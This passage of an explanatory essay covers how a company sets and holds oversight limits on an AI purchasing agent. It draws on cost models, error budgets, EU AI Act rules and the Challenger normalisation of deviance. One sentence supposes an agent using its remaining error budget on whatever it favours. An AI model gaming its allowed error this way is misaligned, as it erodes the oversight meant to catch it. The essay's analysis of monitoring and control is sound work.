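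Halving the drift pressure raises the settled level of alignment as much as doubling the oversight, and the same relationship holds between new error and the correction rate in the recursion. Reducing the pressure can be cheaper, for instance if the company gives the agent simpler contracts that buyers can check quickly. Catalini and colleagues argue that using a second AI system as the checker, which looks cheaper still, multiplies the pressure because the two systems may share blind spots. If it multiplied the pressure by five, alignment would settle at 0.375 instead of 0.75. These values are illustrative, and a company would have to estimate its own drift pressure before using the formula to choose a band.

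Suppose, in the simplest model, that reviewing all open orders costs the company €5,000 a week, and that reviewing a fifth of them costs €1,000 and gives a correction rate of 0.2. New error is still 0.02 a week.

| Correction rate | Residual level | Weekly loss from bad orders | Weekly cost of review | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | €2,000 | €500 | €2,500 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | €1,000 | €1,000 | €2,000 |
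| 0.5 | 0.04 | €400 | €2,500 | €2,900 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | €200 | €5,000 | €5,200 |

The sum is lowest at a correction rate of 0.2. In general, if h is the weekly loss at a deviation of 1 and c is the cost of reviewing everything, the cheapest residual level is

√(νc/h).

If bad orders did four times as much harm, the best level would be half as high, at 0.05.

But a correction rate of 0.2 means buyers look at only 20 orders a week, which is too few to notice most bad weeks reliably. Grading 50 orders raises the total cost by €900 a week. The company could instead combine smaller samples from several weeks, but it would then notice problems later. A calculation that ignores the need for measurement will therefore tend to recommend too little review.

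It will also recommend too little correction if someone else bears the harm. Suppose three quarters of the loss falls on the company's customers. If the company counts only its own quarter, its best correction rate is 0.1, which leaves a fifth of its orders bad. Compared with a rate of 0.2, this saves the company €250 a week but raises the combined loss to the company and its customers by €500. Catalini and colleagues conclude more generally that companies do too little verification when liability is weak. The Australian agency had no say in how much risk OpenAI took with its server, so a band width that suited OpenAI would not have been enough to establish that the risk was acceptable.

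### Error budgets

Software engineers have long made this kind of calculation for online services. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommends setting a service's reliability target below 100% and calls the permitted shortfall its error budget. A target of 99.9% uptime allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Developers may release new features, which sometimes cause faults, until the budget runs out. Releases then stop until the service is reliable enough again.

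The book explains how to choose the target by comparing costs and benefits. For a service with revenue of $1 million, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth about $900, or 0.09% of its revenue. If the improvement costs more than that, the service should keep its wider band.

For the purchasing agent, the budget could be the limit of 5 on the sum of its weekly deviations from week 13 to the end of the year. If the deviations averaged 0.10 a week, the agent would use about 4 of the 5. If they averaged 0.20, the budget would run out after 25 weeks, and a person would then have to approve every order. Unlike a tolerance band alone, the budget sets a rule for what happens once the total reaches the limit.

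An error budget counts all failures equally. That is reasonable when a visitor can reload a page, but a leaked price list shouldn't count the same as an overpriced box of pens. A budget also encourages people to use it up. For a website that is partly the point, since unused budget means developers could have released more. An agent that knows how much of its budget remains could use it on whatever it favours, so the company should still look at where the errors fall.

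### Acceptable risk in EU rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage the risks of those systems, and Article 9 allows some risk to remain. In the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, both the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Judging each hazard separately works like setting a band for each kind of deviation, and the overall judgement covers cases where many small risks add up to a large one.

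Article 9 gives no number for "acceptable" risk. According to the German technology association VDE, the provider assesses the risk and may not put the system on the market if the overall risk is too high. VDE also reads Article 9 as setting no order of priority among safety measures, and says only the technical standard EN 18228 sets one, with safe design first, then protective measures, then user training. But the article requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible, and mentions controls for risks they can't eliminate. That suggests an order, and it fits the case for exact limits wherever a program can enforce them.

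These duties were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026. They now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review lists employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure among the areas covered. An agent that buys office supplies probably isn't covered, but one that manages shop workers, as Luna does in San Francisco, probably would be if a company used it in the EU.

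General-purpose models, such as the one inside the purchasing agent, have separate rules. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is for providers of the models with the most serious risks. Those who sign agree to write down in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, normally using measurable tiers of model capability. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached.

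They also agree to add a safety margin, which must allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, improvements after the test, and safeguards that people get around. The purchasing company similarly needs a margin because its samples miss bad orders, its agent can get worse between reviews, and its checks may fail. But the code lets each provider propose its own tiers and margins, so two providers could measure the same risk and reach different decisions.

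### Limits that creep outwards

People get used to the deviations they tolerate, and may then tolerate larger ones. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would never damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found damage. They calculated that a ring would still seal with more damage than they had seen, so they accepted the damage. Later flights brought worse damage, and the engineers widened the range they regarded as normal. In Vaughan's account they followed the rules, and each decision looked reasonable given the one before.

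Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected to how NASA had used safety margins. When gas burned a third of the way through a ring, officials spoke of a safety factor of three. But the design allowed for no burning, so any damage meant that the engineers did not understand what was happening. A margin calculated from observed deviations is reliable only to the extent that engineers understand why the deviations occur.

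A long run of successes is also weak evidence. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the accident. Even if those flights were independent and equally risky, that record shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of disaster was below about 12% per flight.

Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher, described the pressures behind this movement in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). Managers try to cut costs and workers try to save effort, and both push an organisation towards the boundary of safe operation. Because there are several layers of protection, a lapse in one usually has no visible effect, so nobody sees how close the boundary is. In the purchasing company, a manager might move some reviewers to other work after a quiet year. If the correction rate falls from 0.2 to 0.15, the residual level rises from 0.10 to 0.13. The level will then exceed 0.15 in more weeks, and widening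 the band will be cheaper than bringing the reviewers back.

If the company widens its band by 10% each quarter, the band grows from 0.15 to 0.22 in a year, which uses up the safety margin. A moving reference has the same effect. Suppose the company compares each month's orders with the previous month's, and the share of bad ones rises by 0.01 a month. The measured change is always 0.01, but after twelve months the deviation has grown from 0.10 to 0.22.

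The reviewers can also change. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, people's experience grows with practice and fades at a constant rate, so it settles at a level proportional to how much they practise. If the company's buyers go from spending half their time on purchasing to a tenth, their experience eventually falls to a fifth of its former level. The cost of checking an order is inversely proportional to experience, so it rises fivefold. Worse, the buyers may stop noticing bad orders, which would lower the measured deviation.

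### Keeping the limit in place

A fixed reference guards against much of this. The company can keep a set of old orders that experienced buyers graded before the agent started, and have its reviewers grade them again every few months without seeing the original grades. If the reviewers approve orders that the original buyers would have sent back, their standard has loosened. Letting buyers handle a share of the real orders themselves would help them keep their skill.

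The company should also record the loss it can absorb, the measurement error and the response time it used to set the band's limits. Anyone who proposes widening the band must then show that one of these figures has changed. If buyers start grading 50 orders instead of 20, the company has a good reason to reduce the margin for measurement error. A year without an accident is a weak reason to widen the band because it doesn't change any of the figures by much.

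The people who decide on a wider band should neither run the agent nor benefit from its output. Software should not loosen a limit by itself, for the reasons that Marín and Chaudhary give, and the manager who would otherwise have to pay for more reviewers is also a poor judge. But choosing outsiders is not enough. NASA's formal flight reviews went through several levels of management, and each level came to accept the damage to the rings. Reviewers will probably approve a wider band if they see only a summary that compares this quarter with the last, so they need the original limit and the raw records.

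A fixed reference can also become wrong. If paper prices double, the old grades will make sensible orders look overpriced, and the alarms will be of little use. The company has to update the reference sometimes, preferably on a date it chose in advance rather than after a bad result. It can measure the agent against both versions for a few months. If the deviation is 0.18 on the old reference and 0.11 on the new one, someone should be able to explain the difference order by order.

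A specification should set both a recovery window for the agent and a deadline for reporting an excursion to the people it may have harmed. While OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach but had not reported it, the agency could neither fix the vulnerability nor judge the harm.
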